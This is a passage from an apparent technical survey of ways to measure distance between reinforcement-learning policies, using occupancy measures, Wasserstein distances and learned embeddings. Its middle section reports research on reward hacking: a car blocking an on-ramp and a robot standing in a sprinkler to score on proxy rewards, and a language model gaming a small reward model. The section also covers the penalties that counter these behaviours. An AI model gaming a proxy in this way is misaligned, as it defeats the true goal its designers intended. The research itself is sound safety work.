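J_r(π) − J_r(π′) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ (d(s,a) − d′(s,a)) r(s,a).

For two fixed policies, the maximum of Σ (d − d′) r over a class of reward functions r is an integral probability metric. It equals 1−γ times the largest return gap that any reward in the class could produce between the two policies.

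For total variation, the class contains every reward function with values between 0 and 1. The reward function that gives the largest gap is 1 wherever the first policy spends more time than the second and 0 everywhere else. The sum is then the first policy's total excess, which equals half the sum of absolute differences because excesses and shortfalls balance. For Left and Right, this reward is 1 for everything Left does. Left's return is 10 and Right's is 0, and multiplying the gap by 1−γ gives 1.

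For the successor-feature distance, the class contains rewards that are linear in the features, r = w·φ, where the weight vector w has length at most 1. In *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) use the fact that a policy's average reward is then w·ψ. The gap between two policies' average rewards is therefore w·(ψ − ψ′). It is largest when w is the unit vector in the direction of ψ − ψ′, where it equals ‖ψ − ψ′‖.

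For the MMD, the class is the unit ball of the kernel's function space. This space contains weighted sums of similarity scores, r(x) = Σ c_i k(x, x_i), and their limits. The size of such a sum is the square root of Σ c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j), taken over all i and j, and the unit ball contains the functions of size at most 1. With a smooth kernel, a reward that changes sharply between neighbouring states has a large size, so the class allows sharp changes only if they are small. The reward with the largest gap increases with a state's similarity to those the first policy visits and decreases with its similarity to those the second visits.

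| Distance | Class of rewards |
|---|---|
| Total variation | Any reward between 0 and 1 |
| MMD | Functions of size at most 1 in the kernel's space |
| Successor features | w·φ, with w of length at most 1 |

A Wasserstein distance uses the class of rewards that change at a limited rate as the state changes. The KL and chi-squared divergences are not integral probability metrics, but the square root of chi-squared is the largest gap in expected reward between the two policies, over rewards whose standard deviation is at most 1 under the second policy. Because this class depends on the second policy, the chi-squared divergence isn't symmetric.

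The identity also gives a bound on the return gap for a known reward. Suppose all rewards lie between r_min and r_max. Subtracting r_min from every reward lowers both returns equally, so it doesn't affect the gap. Dividing by r_max − r_min then puts the rewards between 0 and 1, where total variation limits the sum. Undoing these steps gives

|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ (r_max − r_min) TV(d, d′) / (1−γ).

For Left and Shuttle, the total variation is 0.9 and the rewards are 0 and 1, so the returns can differ by at most 9. The actual gap is 4.26. The bound is loose because it also covers rewards that depend on the action, such as one given only for staying in a room. The charger's reward depends only on the state, so the bound also holds with state-only occupancy. The total variation between the two policies' state occupancies is 0.426, so the bound becomes 4.26, which equals the actual gap.

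Two policies a small distance apart must therefore have similar returns, but policies far apart can too. For example, Left and Right are at the maximum distance, and both have a return of 9. The distance measures how far apart the returns could be under some reward in the class, but it doesn't identify which reward produced either policy.

### Nearby states, hidden actions and lost order

Total variation treats any two different states as completely different. Suppose two robots stand still at different points on a line. The total variation between their state occupancies is 1 whether the points are a centimetre or ten metres apart. KL and chi-squared are infinite in both cases. An MMD with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/2h²), reflects how far apart the points are when they are close. The table uses a bandwidth h of one metre.

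| Distance between the robots | Total variation | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 m | 1 | 0.89 |
| 3 m | 1 | 1.41 |
| 10 m | 1 | 1.41 |

The MMD also saturates beyond about three bandwidths. A larger bandwidth extends its range but makes it less sensitive to small differences. Binning has a similar drawback. It treats two robots on either side of a bin's edge as completely different, but two at opposite ends of the same bin as identical.

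State-only occupancy gives the two-button policies a distance of zero, which is usually what one wants. But if the second button used more electricity and the reward included that cost, the policies would have different returns even though the distance between them was still zero. Laidlaw and colleagues prove their main result for state-action occupancy, and their extension to state-only occupancy requires that the reward not depend on the action.

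The discount factor also affects the distance. Suppose two policies take different ten-step routes to the same charger, share no states on the way after the start, and then stay at the charger. Their total variation is the weight of the first ten steps, 1 − γ^10, which is 0.65 for γ = 0.9 and 0.10 for γ = 0.99. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues use the long-run average instead of a discount, which would make the distance zero. The long-run average leaves out how a policy reaches the place where it settles but includes how it moves once there.

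Occupancy measures also do not record the order of events or how they are related. Suppose a robot takes a left or right corridor to a middle room, then chooses between left and right corridors again. One policy, Repeat, picks the first corridor at random and then repeats that choice. Another, Independent, picks at random both times. Both policies take each corridor half the time at each stage, so their state-action occupancy measures are equal and all five distances are zero.

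Their trajectories differ, however:

| Trajectory | Repeat | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Left, right | 0 | 0.25 |
| Right, left | 0 | 0.25 |
| Right, right | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The total variation between the trajectory distributions is half of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25, which is 0.5. No reward on single state-action pairs can distinguish the two policies. A reward for using both a left and a right corridor in the same episode can, because Independent earns it in half of its episodes and Repeat never does.

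This can happen because Repeat has to remember its first choice in the middle room. For policies that depend only on the current state, equal occupancy measures still imply equal trajectory distributions. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* proves that, under mild conditions, every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure. In its example, one policy repeats an action a fixed number of times and then ends the episode, while its counterpart ends the episode with a fixed probability at each step. If the first policy repeats the action nine times and there is no discounting, that probability is 0.1. The counterpart also repeats the action nine times on average, but it stops immediately in a tenth of its episodes.

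The problem can also affect memoryless policies when the comparison leaves out part of the state. If the state recorded the robot's first choice, Repeat would need no memory, and the full occupancy measures would differ. But the measures would still be equal if they were computed over bins or features based only on the robot's location.

### Keeping a policy close to a trusted one

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw and colleagues, compares action distances and occupancy distances directly. It concerns reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on a proxy reward but badly on the true reward that the proxy stands for. The researchers train a new policy on the proxy reward minus a penalty for its distance from a base policy whose behaviour is acceptable, then measure the new policy's true reward.

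They ran this experiment in five environments:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is the average speed of all cars and the true reward is based on commuting time. Without a penalty, a controlled car blocks the on-ramp so that the highway traffic can move faster.
- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- In the glucose simulator, the policy gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. The proxy emphasises the cost of insulin, while the true reward measures the patient's health risk.
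- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.
- In the last environment, a language model learns to please a small reward model, and a larger one provides the true reward.

For the language model, action and occupancy divergences are the same, because each episode is one prompt and one response. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs in the other four environments, at the best penalty strength for that method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

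| Penalty on distance from the base policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 2.4 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 6.3 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.3 | −74.8 | 6.2 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.2 | −58.4 | 7.1 |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.7 | −54.7 | 9.1 |
| State-action pairs, KL | −1.25 | −11.7 | −48.9 | 6.9 |
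| State-action pairs, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.2 | −47.6 | 9.2 |
| Base policy, for comparison | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 5.9 |

The penalty on state-action occupancy beat the penalty on actions in all four environments, with either divergence. The difference was small in traffic and large in glucose, where the action penalties did not improve on the base policy. State-only occupancy did best in the pandemic simulator, but in traffic its chi-squared version barely improved on the base policy. The researchers chose each penalty strength by the true reward it produced, which a designer with only the proxy could not do. However, they found that occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths than action penalties.

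The glucose simulator shows why the two kinds of distance differ. Laidlaw and colleagues plot a policy that stays close to the base policy in its action distribution but tends to give slightly less insulin, because insulin costs money. These reductions accumulate until the patient's glucose is typically far outside the healthy range. The action distance is small because each dose is nearly normal, while the occupancy distance is large because the patient spends most of the time in states that are rare under the base policy.

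They also prove that the problem extends beyond KL and chi-squared to a broad class of divergences between action distributions. For any divergence in this class and any way of scaling the penalty, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalised score while lowering the true reward. Their construction uses a good state that the base policy leaves with probability 1−γ at each step and the new policy leaves with probability 2(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, these probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, so the total variation distance between the action distributions in that state is 0.01. Starting from the good state, however, the base policy spends 50% of its discounted time there and the new policy spends 34%. As γ approaches 1, the total variation distance approaches zero, while the shares of time approach a half and a third.

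A penalty on the chi-squared occupancy divergence comes with a guarantee. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy, and measure each in its own standard deviations. The part of the proxy that is unrelated to the true reward then has a standard deviation of √(1−r²). By the chi-squared identity above, a policy can gain at most √((1−r²)χ²) from this part, and any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward:

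gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) ( gain in proxy − √((1−r²)χ²) ).

With r = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, any gain of more than 0.6 standard deviations in the proxy guarantees a gain in the true reward. The guarantee requires the new policy to avoid state-action pairs that the base policy never visits.

### Searching for different policies

Other researchers use these distances to train policies that behave differently. An early example is the diversity-inducing policy gradient of Masood and Doshi-Velez, which trains policies one at a time and rewards each for its squared MMD from the nearest earlier one. It applies the MMD to trajectories rather than occupancy measures, with a kernel that compares vectors listing the states and actions of the first N steps in order, so it can distinguish Repeat from Independent. Two to four policies trained this way covered the intended solutions of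 the test tasks, as did ten policies from ordinary training with random restarts.

*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) compares policies by their successor features, ψ. DOMiNO trains a set of policies together, and each must keep at least a chosen fraction of the best return. Within that limit, policy i receives an extra reward of φ(s,a)·(ψ_i − ψ_j), where φ(s,a) are the features of a state and action and j is the policy closest to i. Apart from scale, this is the reward that gives the largest difference in return between the two policies. With the fraction set to 0.9, ten policies for a simulated walker learned to stand on both legs, on either leg, with the legs spread and while stamping.

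The features here were the positions and velocities of the walker's joints. Zahavy and colleagues warn that the choice of features can greatly affect what the policies learn. They compared a set of policies trained to differ in joint positions and velocities with a set trained to differ in features learned by a neural network. Measured by joint positions and velocities, the first set had a diversity score of 1.21 and the second 1.01. Measured by the learned features, the first set scored 2.14 and the second 2.35. Each set was more diverse when measured by the features it was trained on, so the ranking of the two sets depends on which features are used.

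Feiden and Garcke (2025), in *Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Through the Occupancy Measure*, tried to avoid choosing features by hand. They ran each policy once, divided the state-action space into 501 bins and recorded the share of steps in each bin, which they used as the policy's occupancy. An evolutionary algorithm then grouped policies with similar occupancy and kept the best policy in each group. They wanted this variety to help avoid dead ends, so they counted how many of ten runs solved each task. They compared occupancy with a descriptor chosen for the task (usually the robot's final position), ten snapshots of the trajectory, a learned summary called Aurora, and random grouping.

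| Basis for grouping policies | Walker | Point maze | Ant with trap | Ant in maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Task-specific descriptor | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Snapshots | 10 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Aurora | 6 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Random | 10 | 2 | 10 | 5 |

Occupancy did about as well as the task-specific descriptor. The strongest evidence comes from the point maze, where a particle has to pass two walls. In the walker and ant-trap tasks, random grouping also succeeded every time, so those tasks provide little evidence about whether occupancy captures useful differences. A single run per policy gives a noisy estimate of occupancy when the environment is random. Feiden and Garcke point out that one can average occupancy over several runs, which makes more sense than averaging final positions. If a robot ends half its runs at each of two exits, its average final position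 is between them, where it may never go.

Fraschini and colleagues generated 50,000 random policies in each of three simulated environments, then compared the top 5% by an action score with the top 5% by an occupancy score. The action score measured how much a policy's actions differed from those of its nearest neighbours. The occupancy score added the spread of the policy's state visits to the KL divergence of those visits from the population's pooled visits. Selecting by action score often discarded rare policies that did well on tasks such as spinning a robotic arm quickly, while selecting by occupancy score kept more of them. Some of this advantage may come from the spread term, which is higher for policies that visit a wide range of states, even if those policies aren't unusual.

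They then trained networks to compress the kept policies, which had over a thousand parameters each, into at most eight numbers. They trained one version to reproduce the policies' actions and another to reproduce their pooled state visits. In the two simpler environments, a car in a valley and the robotic arm, searching the compressed policies for good ones worked about equally well with either version. In the third, a one-legged hopping robot, the version based on actions failed, while the version based on state visits performed competitively with standard training methods.

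Episode length is one likely reason for the difference. Fraschini and colleagues cite a bound under which the divergence between two policies' state visits is at most the number of steps times the largest divergence between their actions in any state. The arm's episodes last 50 steps and the hopper's last up to 1,000. If the largest action divergence is 0.01, the bound is 0.5 for the arm and up to 10 for the hopper.

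## Wasserstein distances over states and trajectories

Total variation does not depend on how far apart two states are, and the MMD saturates at large separations. A Wasserstein distance keeps growing with the separation because it measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It can therefore compare policies that never visit the same state, but it requires first choosing a distance between states.

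### Moving probability at the least cost

Let μ and ν be two distributions, and let the ground cost c(x,y) be the cost of moving one unit of probability from x to y. A transport plan Γ(x,y) lists how much probability to move from each x to each y. It has to take exactly μ(x) from each x and deliver exactly ν(y) to each y. The transport cost between μ and ν is the cost of the cheapest plan:

T(μ, ν) = min_Γ Σ Γ(x,y) c(x,y).

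If c is a distance d raised to the power p, the p-th root of T is the Wasserstein-p distance, W_p. W1 uses d itself as the cost, and the W2 between Gaussian actions used d². W_p is a metric if d is. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), uses the term "Wasserstein distance" only for costs of this form.

Suppose three policies always finish an episode at 0, 1 and 10 metres along a corridor, respectively. Each pair has only one transport plan, which moves all the probability mass from one point to the other.

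| Final positions | Total variation | W1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0 and 10 | 1 | 10 |

With more points there is a choice of plans. Suppose policy A finishes at 0 or 4 metres with equal probability, and policy B at 1 or 10. Let x be the probability moved from 0 to 1. The rest of the probability at 0, which is 0.5 − x, must go to 10. Position 1 still needs 0.5 − x, which comes from 4, and the remaining x at 4 goes to 10. The total cost is

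x + 10(0.5 − x) + 3(0.5 − x) + 6x = 6.5 − 6x.

Since x can be at most 0.5, the minimum is 3.5. The plan that achieves it moves 0 to 1 and 4 to 10, keeping the points in order. On a line, matching in order is always optimal for W1, so you can compute it for two equal-sized samples by sorting both and averaging the distances between matched points.

For the charger robot, we can count the hall as one step from each room and the rooms as two steps from each other. The table compares state occupancies.

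| Pair | Total variation | W1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left – Shuttle | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Left – Coin | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Left – Right | 0.90 | 1.80 |

Shuttle and Coin are about equally far from Left in total variation, but in W1 Coin is twice as far as Shuttle, because probability has to move to the opposite room instead of the hall.

W1 multiplies probability by distance, which can hide rare events. If two policies behave identically in 99% of episodes but finish 500 metres apart in the other 1%, their W1 is 5. Two policies that always finish 5 metres apart have the same W1. Partial transport, a variant that Zhu and colleagues describe, moves only a chosen share of the probability. With a share of 99%, its value would be 0 for the first pair and 4.95 for the second.

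### A score that separates two behaviours

W1 also has a dual form, which replaces the search for a plan with a search for a function:

W1(μ, ν) = max_g ( E_μ[g] − E_ν[g] ),

where g ranges over the 1-Lipschitz functions, those whose values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between the points. W1 is therefore an integral probability metric.

For any plan Γ, the gap between the two averages of g is Σ Γ(x,y)(g(x) − g(y)), which cannot exceed the plan's average distance, Σ Γ(x,y) d(x,y). This holds for every allowed function g and every plan, which proves one half of the result. In the corridor example, g(x) = −x averages −2 under A and −5.5 under B, a gap of 3.5. The plan above has an average distance of 3.5 too, so no allowed function has a larger gap and no plan has a smaller average distance.

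The best g is a score that tends to be higher where the first policy puts more of its probability and lower where the second does. A neural network can learn g from samples of the two behaviours, as long as training keeps the network's slope below 1. Zhu and colleagues warn that this constraint is hard to enforce and that the network can overfit small samples.

If g is a reward, the dual form limits the difference in return. Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Exploration in RL*, use a known bound for rewards that change by at most L per unit of distance:

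|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ L · W1(d, d′) / (1−γ).

The charger's reward changes by 1 between the hall and a room, so L is 1. The bound for Left and Shuttle is then 4.26, the same as the bound from total variation between their state occupancies.

### Entropic smoothing

Finding the exact plan for two samples of N points takes time that grows roughly as N³ log N. Training methods may need a new distance at every update, so many of them solve an easier problem:

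min_Γ Σ Γ(x,y) c(x,y) + ε KL(Γ ‖ μ⊗ν).

Here μ⊗ν is the plan that spreads the probability from every x over all the y's in proportion to ν, regardless of distance. The second term pulls the solution towards this plan, with a strength set by ε. Sinkhorn's algorithm solves the problem by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix until their totals match μ and ν, and each pass takes about N² operations. The solution changes smoothly as the samples move, which makes gradients more stable during training.

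With smoothing, a distribution's distance from itself is no longer zero, which matters when setting thresholds. For example, a policy that finishes at 0 or 1 with equal probability has a smoothed cost to itself of 0.07 for ε = 0.1 and 0.38 for ε = 1. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting half of each distribution's cost to itself, but it is still not a metric. Zhu and colleagues recommend choosing ε on the scale of typical ground costs. A much smaller ε makes the algorithm slow and numerically unstable, while a much larger one spreads the plan so widely that ground costs hardly affect it.

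### Actions, state visits and whole trajectories

A "Wasserstein distance between two policies" can compare their action distributions in each state, the distributions of states they visit, or their distributions over whole trajectories, and these comparisons can give completely different results.

The policies that press different buttons to move left, for example, are some distance apart in their actions but not in their state visits.

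Repeat and Independent, the two policies that choose between corridors twice, also have identical state-visit distributions. To compare their trajectories, let the ground distance be the number of corridor choices that differ. Repeat takes left-left half the time and right-right half the time, while Independent takes all four routes equally often. An optimal transport plan moves a quarter of the probability from left-left to left-right and a quarter from right-right to right-left. Each move changes one choice, so W1 is 0.5.

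A related calculation compares two individual episodes. It treats each one as an unordered collection of states (a "bag of states") and finds the matching that minimises the total distance between paired states. The result is a distance between two trajectories, so it can serve as the ground cost when comparing policies.

### What counts as a similar trajectory

Suppose a robot patrols a square courtyard with corners P, Q, R and S and sides of one metre, and we record its position at six time steps:

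- Clockwise: P, Q, R, S, P, P
- Late: P, P, Q, R, S, P
- Anticlockwise: P, S, R, Q, P, P
- Idle: P, P, P, P, P, P

If each policy always produces one of these trajectories, the W1 distance between two policies equals the ground cost between their trajectories. The table gives the distance from Clockwise under five ground costs.

| Ground cost | Late | Anticlockwise | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step distance | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
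| Time-warped alignment | 0 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Bag of states | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Final position | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in distance walked | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The step-by-step distance compares the positions at each time and averages the results. By this measure, Late is the furthest of the three from Clockwise, further than a robot that never moves. The measure keeps the order of events, but the same route at a different time counts as different.

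In *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024) consider this distance for training varied policies on industrial control problems. They point out that maximising its average over all pairs can produce one outlier while the other policies are optimised mainly for reward. They therefore maximise the smallest distance between any two policies.

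Time-warped alignment matches the two sequences in order but lets one state match several consecutive states in the other. It uses the matching with the smallest total distance, and the table shows this total divided by six for comparison. The alignment ignores differences in speed, which makes sense for a robot delivering parcels but not for one crossing a road between cars. The alignment distance also violates the triangle inequality, so a transport distance built on it isn't a metric.

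The bag of states ignores order, so it can't distinguish a clockwise patrol from an anticlockwise one. Zhu and colleagues describe a compromise, TemporalOT, which matches only states whose time steps are close. In the courtyard, Clockwise reaches Q at the second step and Anticlockwise at the fourth. The distance is still zero if matched states can be up to two steps apart, but it becomes positive if the limit is one step. TemporalOT also compares short runs of observations instead of single ones.

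Comparing only final positions leaves out everything before the end, so here it can't distinguish a full patrol from no patrol. A summary leaves out whatever its designer didn't include. For example, distance walked separates Idle from the others but not Clockwise from Anticlockwise, whereas a count of clockwise laps would separate those two as well.

### Metres, degrees and radians

Even after choosing the features, one has to choose their units. Suppose three policies always finish with a robot arm in these positions:

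| Policy | Position of the base | Joint angle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 m | 0° |
| B | 2 m | 0° |
| C | 0 m | 30° |

Let the ground cost be the Euclidean distance between the two-number descriptions. The results depend on how we write the angle.

| Unit of angle | A – B | A – C | B – C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees | 2 | 30 | 30.07 |
| Radians | 2 | 0.52 | 2.07 |

In degrees, A is much further from C than from B, but in radians the order reverses. With a threshold of 1, all three policies count as distinct in degrees, but A and C count as the same in radians. Total variation would be 1 for every pair in either unit, so it avoids this problem only by ignoring the size of the differences.

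Zhu and colleagues recommend normalising features that have different units, so that none dominates. One way is to divide each feature by its range across the policies. A is then at a distance of 1 from both B and C. But if a fourth policy moves the base 20 metres, the range of positions grows tenfold and the distance from A to B falls to 0.1. Normalising removes the dependence on units but makes the distance depend on which other policies are present. It also gives the full range of every feature the same importance, although whether two metres matter more than 30 degrees depends on what the arm is for.

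### Learning to score behaviours

Abdullah, Pacchiano and Draief (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Distance Regularisation, with Applications to Multipolicy Learning*, proposed adding a Wasserstein distance between trajectory distributions to the training objective. One of their motivations was the control of telecommunications networks, where an operator might want a backup policy that relies on different links. They map each trajectory to a point in a metric space and maximise

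return + λ W(μ_θ, ν),

where μ_θ is the policy's distribution of points, ν is a distribution to compare it with, and W is a smoothed distance. A positive λ pushes the policy away from ν and a negative one pulls it closer.

They tested attraction on a hilly 7 × 10 grid, describing each trajectory by the share of time it spent in each cell. Training with attraction often found a nearly optimal route, while ordinary training often didn't. However, ν was the optimal route, so the experiment shows that the distance can guide a policy towards a known behaviour but doesn't show that it helps to discover one. In a second test, two policies moved on a plane with two goals, and the distance compared their horizontal positions. After about 100 updates, the policies settled on different goals.

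The later paper by Pacchiano and colleagues develops this into a general framework. A behavioural embedding map Φ turns each trajectory into a point, such as its final state, and the distribution of these points represents the policy. Many trajectories can map to the same point, so the probability of a point is hard to calculate, and therefore so is the KL divergence. Calculating a transport cost requires only samples and a ground cost between points.

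The framework learns a pair of scores called behavioural test functions, one for each policy. Without smoothing, the dual form requires that λ₁(x) − λ₂(y) ≤ C(x,y) for every pair of points, where C is the ground cost. Smoothing replaces this rule with a penalty. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Sample a point x from the first policy and a point y from the second.
2. Compare the difference between their scores, λ₁(x) − λ₂(y), with the ground cost C(x,y).
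3. If the difference is smaller, raise the score near x and lower it near y. If it is larger, do the reverse.

The first policy's score ends up high for trajectories that are common under that policy and rare under the other. Adding the score to the reward pushes the policies apart, and subtracting it pulls them together.

Pacchiano and colleagues also state a lemma on when zero distance means two policies are equal. It assumes finitely many states and actions, fixed-length episodes and no smoothing. The embedding counts how often each state-action pair occurs in an episode, and the ground cost adds up the differences between counts, each raised to a power p ≥ 1. If the distance is zero, the optimal transport plan matches only episodes with identical counts, so the expected counts are equal too. As with occupancy measures, this implies equal action probabilities in every state the policies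 visit.

The conclusion doesn't cover unvisited states, such as those in the room where Left and its variant differ. It also depends on the embedding. If trajectories are embedded as their final positions, the distance between Clockwise and Idle is zero, even though they choose different actions at P, where both start.

A second result uses an embedding that counts only state visits. Training methods often predict an updated policy's return using the states that the old policy visited. The prediction error is at most ε Σ |ρ(s) − ρ′(s)|, where ρ(s) and ρ′(s) are the two policies' expected numbers of visits to state s, and ε is the largest advantage. An action's advantage is how much better or worse it is than the old policy's usual behaviour in that state. The sum of differences cannot exceed the W1 between the policies' distributions of visit counts, so keeping W1 below δ keeps the error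 below δε. W1 can be larger than this sum because it compares individual episodes. For Repeat and Independent, the sum is 0 but W1 is 1, because matching the two distributions requires changing two counts in half of the episodes.

The main experiments tested whether these distances improve training:

- **Limiting updates.** Trust region policy optimisation keeps each update small by limiting the KL divergence between the old and new action distributions. Replacing KL with a Wasserstein distance improved performance in all six control tasks, with five seeds each. The embedding was the sequence of actions, for which the distance reduces to an average of action distances over states. The result therefore supports Wasserstein distances between actions, and the guarantee based on visit counts doesn't cover it.
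- **Getting around a wall.** A moving point and a four-legged robot had to reach a goal behind a barrier, with a reward that encouraged them to walk straight into it. A method that rewarded policies for a large Wasserstein distance from their recent predecessors was the only one to reach the goal in both tasks. One of the methods it beat also rewarded novelty, but used a Euclidean distance between single descriptions.
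- **Comparing distances.** On a simulated swimmer with deliberately few samples per update, the researchers also tried total variation and the KL, Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger divergences on the same kind of embedding. None of these helped, while the Wasserstein distance led to effective policies. This is the most direct evidence that the ground cost added something, though it comes from one task.

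Whether the method worked depended on the embedding. The moving point got past the wall when the embedding was its final state or its reward-to-go (the total reward still to come at each step), but not when it was the list of all states visited. The four-legged robot learned to walk only with reward-to-go. But an embedding that helps training can be useless for counting distinct policies. Reward-to-go gives Left and Right a distance of zero, because they earn the same rewards at the same times.

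Pacchiano and colleagues also compare policies on a fixed set of probe states by transporting state-output pairs from one policy to the other. Suppose there are two probe states, at positions 0 and 0.1. One policy outputs 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and another does the opposite. Their outputs differ by 1 in both states, but the optimal plan matches equal outputs across the two states, so the distance is only 0.1. If a doorway lies between the two positions, that small distance could be badly misleading.

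### The path of learning

Nkhumise and colleagues use W1 between state-action occupancy measures to study how policies change during training. Each update moves the policy some distance, and the sum of these distances is the length of the path. Dividing this length by the direct distance from the first policy to the last gives the effort of sequential learning. The optimal movement ratio is the share of the path's length from updates that bring the policy closer to the optimal one.

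If successive policies were at positions 0, 3, 1 and 4 on a line, the path length would be 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 and the direct distance would be 4, so the effort would be 8/4 = 2. The first and last moves approach the end point, so the ratio of movement towards the end point to total movement would be 6/8, or 0.75. The effort is never below 1 because the Wasserstein distance satisfies the triangle inequality. A divergence such as KL doesn't satisfy it, so it couldn't guarantee this bound.

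The table gives averages over 40 runs for several algorithms trained to cross a 5 × 5 grid with predictable moves and frequent rewards.

| Algorithm | Updates needed | Effort | Optimal movement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRL | 34 | 23.2 | 0.52 |
| UCRL2 | 61 | 47.2 | 0.49 |
| Q-learning with random exploration | 672 | 6.3 | 0.61 |
| SAC | 980 | 9.3 | 0.58 |

SAC, a neural-network method, needed almost 30 times as many updates as PSRL, which explores by sampling from a probability distribution over possible environments. But SAC took a much more direct path, because many of its updates changed the policy only slightly or not at all. When moves had random outcomes, PSRL's path was more direct, with an effort of 55 compared with 445 for SAC in the runs that succeeded. Two algorithms can therefore reach equally good policies through very different sequences of behaviour.

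The measure is less informative when there are many updates. The researchers estimate each distance from sampled episodes, and their bound on the total error grows in proportion to the number of updates. In Mountain Car, a continuous task in which a car has to climb a hill, SAC and another algorithm, DDPG, needed over 20,000 updates and had ratios of about 0.5, which aimless movement would produce. Some of their measured effort (1,619 for SAC and 1,881 for DDPG) may be sampling noise.

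### High dimensions and open choices

Sampling error is a serious problem when states have many dimensions. For widely spread distributions in d dimensions, with d above 2, the W1 between a sample of n points and its source typically shrinks only as n^(−1/d). Halving it takes 8 times as many points in three dimensions and about a million times as many in 20. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend computing distances between features rather than raw observations.

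Another option is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the points onto many random lines and averages the distances along those lines. Each of these distances is quick to compute because it only requires sorting. The sliced distance is on a different scale from W1, so a threshold for one doesn't carry over to the other. For example, two point masses one unit apart in 100 dimensions have a W1 of 1 and an average sliced distance of only about 0.08. Zhu and colleagues stress that slicing, smoothing and small batches all change the problem being solved, and they found no unified procedure for setting the parameters.

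Zhu and colleagues also question how much of the benefit comes from transport. In imitation learning, some methods use a transport plan to reward an agent for states that match an expert's. The survey discusses results from Dong, Omori and Ross (2026), who found that simpler rules based on closeness to the expert's states can do as well on broad benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues call for experiments that separate the effect of the transport plan from that of the features. They also list long trajectories as an unsolved problem, because matching states within short time windows doesn't capture how behaviour unfolds over a long episode.

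## Learned behaviour embeddings

A Wasserstein distance needs a ground cost, and choosing its features and units by hand is hard when a trajectory contains thousands of numbers. Many researchers instead train a neural network, called an encoder, to turn each trajectory into a short vector, and use the distance between vectors as the distance between behaviours.

Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, use the standard method. They run each policy 50 times, encode each trajectory as a vector, and average the 50 vectors to get one vector for the policy. They then find each policy's nearest neighbours.

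The averaging step already loses information, just as averaging final positions does. For example, a policy that always stops 5 metres along a corridor has the same average final position as one that stops at 0 or 10 metres with equal probability, but the W1 distance between their final-position distributions is 5 metres.

The encoder loses much more information. It may have only 64 numbers to describe a whole episode, and it keeps whatever lowers its training loss. The training signal therefore determines which changes to a trajectory alter the vector and which the encoder is invariant to.

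### Reconstructing states or actions

An autoencoder adds a second network, the decoder g, which rebuilds the trajectory x from its vector z. Training minimises the average of ‖x − g(z)‖².

Minimising this loss favours the features that vary most. Suppose a walker's position varies between trajectories with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and its ankle angle varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians. Storing the position removes 4 units of squared error, while storing the angle removes 0.01. A one-number vector will therefore hold the position, and two gaits that pass through the same positions will get the same vector. The outcome depends on the units, as it does for a ground cost.

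Other decoders receive the state and predict only the action. The loss is −Σ log π(a_t|s_t, z), summed over the steps of the trajectory, so the vector z only needs to hold information about the action that the state doesn't already provide. This loss separates two policies that press different buttons to move left, whereas reconstructing only the states doesn't require their vectors to differ.

But an action loss can give little weight to a choice with large consequences. In a 100-step episode from Left or Right, the charger policies that differ only in the hall, the decoder has to guess the first action if the vector doesn't record which policy is running. Its loss at that step is log 2, or 0.69. It can predict every later action perfectly, because each one is "stay", so the average loss is 0.007 per step. A decoder that had to predict the robot's location would have a loss of 0.69 at each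 of the 99 steps in a room, so the same omission would add about a hundred times as much to the total loss.

Fraschini and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they compressed each policy for the hopping robot into two numbers. Starting from the same selection of policies, a loss on actions scattered the high-scoring ones across the resulting map, while a loss on pooled state visits gathered them into connected regions. They judged the maps by eye, and their encoder took the policies' parameters as input rather than trajectories.

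### Contrastive learning

A contrastive encoder doesn't rebuild anything. Training shows it pairs of inputs that should have similar vectors, called positives, along with others that should not, called negatives. The most common loss is InfoNCE:

ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/ρ) / Σ exp(sim(z, z′)/ρ) ].

Here z is the vector of one input, the anchor, and z⁺ is the vector of its positive. The sum runs over the positive and all the negatives. The similarity sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the temperature ρ sets how heavily the loss weights the vectors most similar to the anchor.

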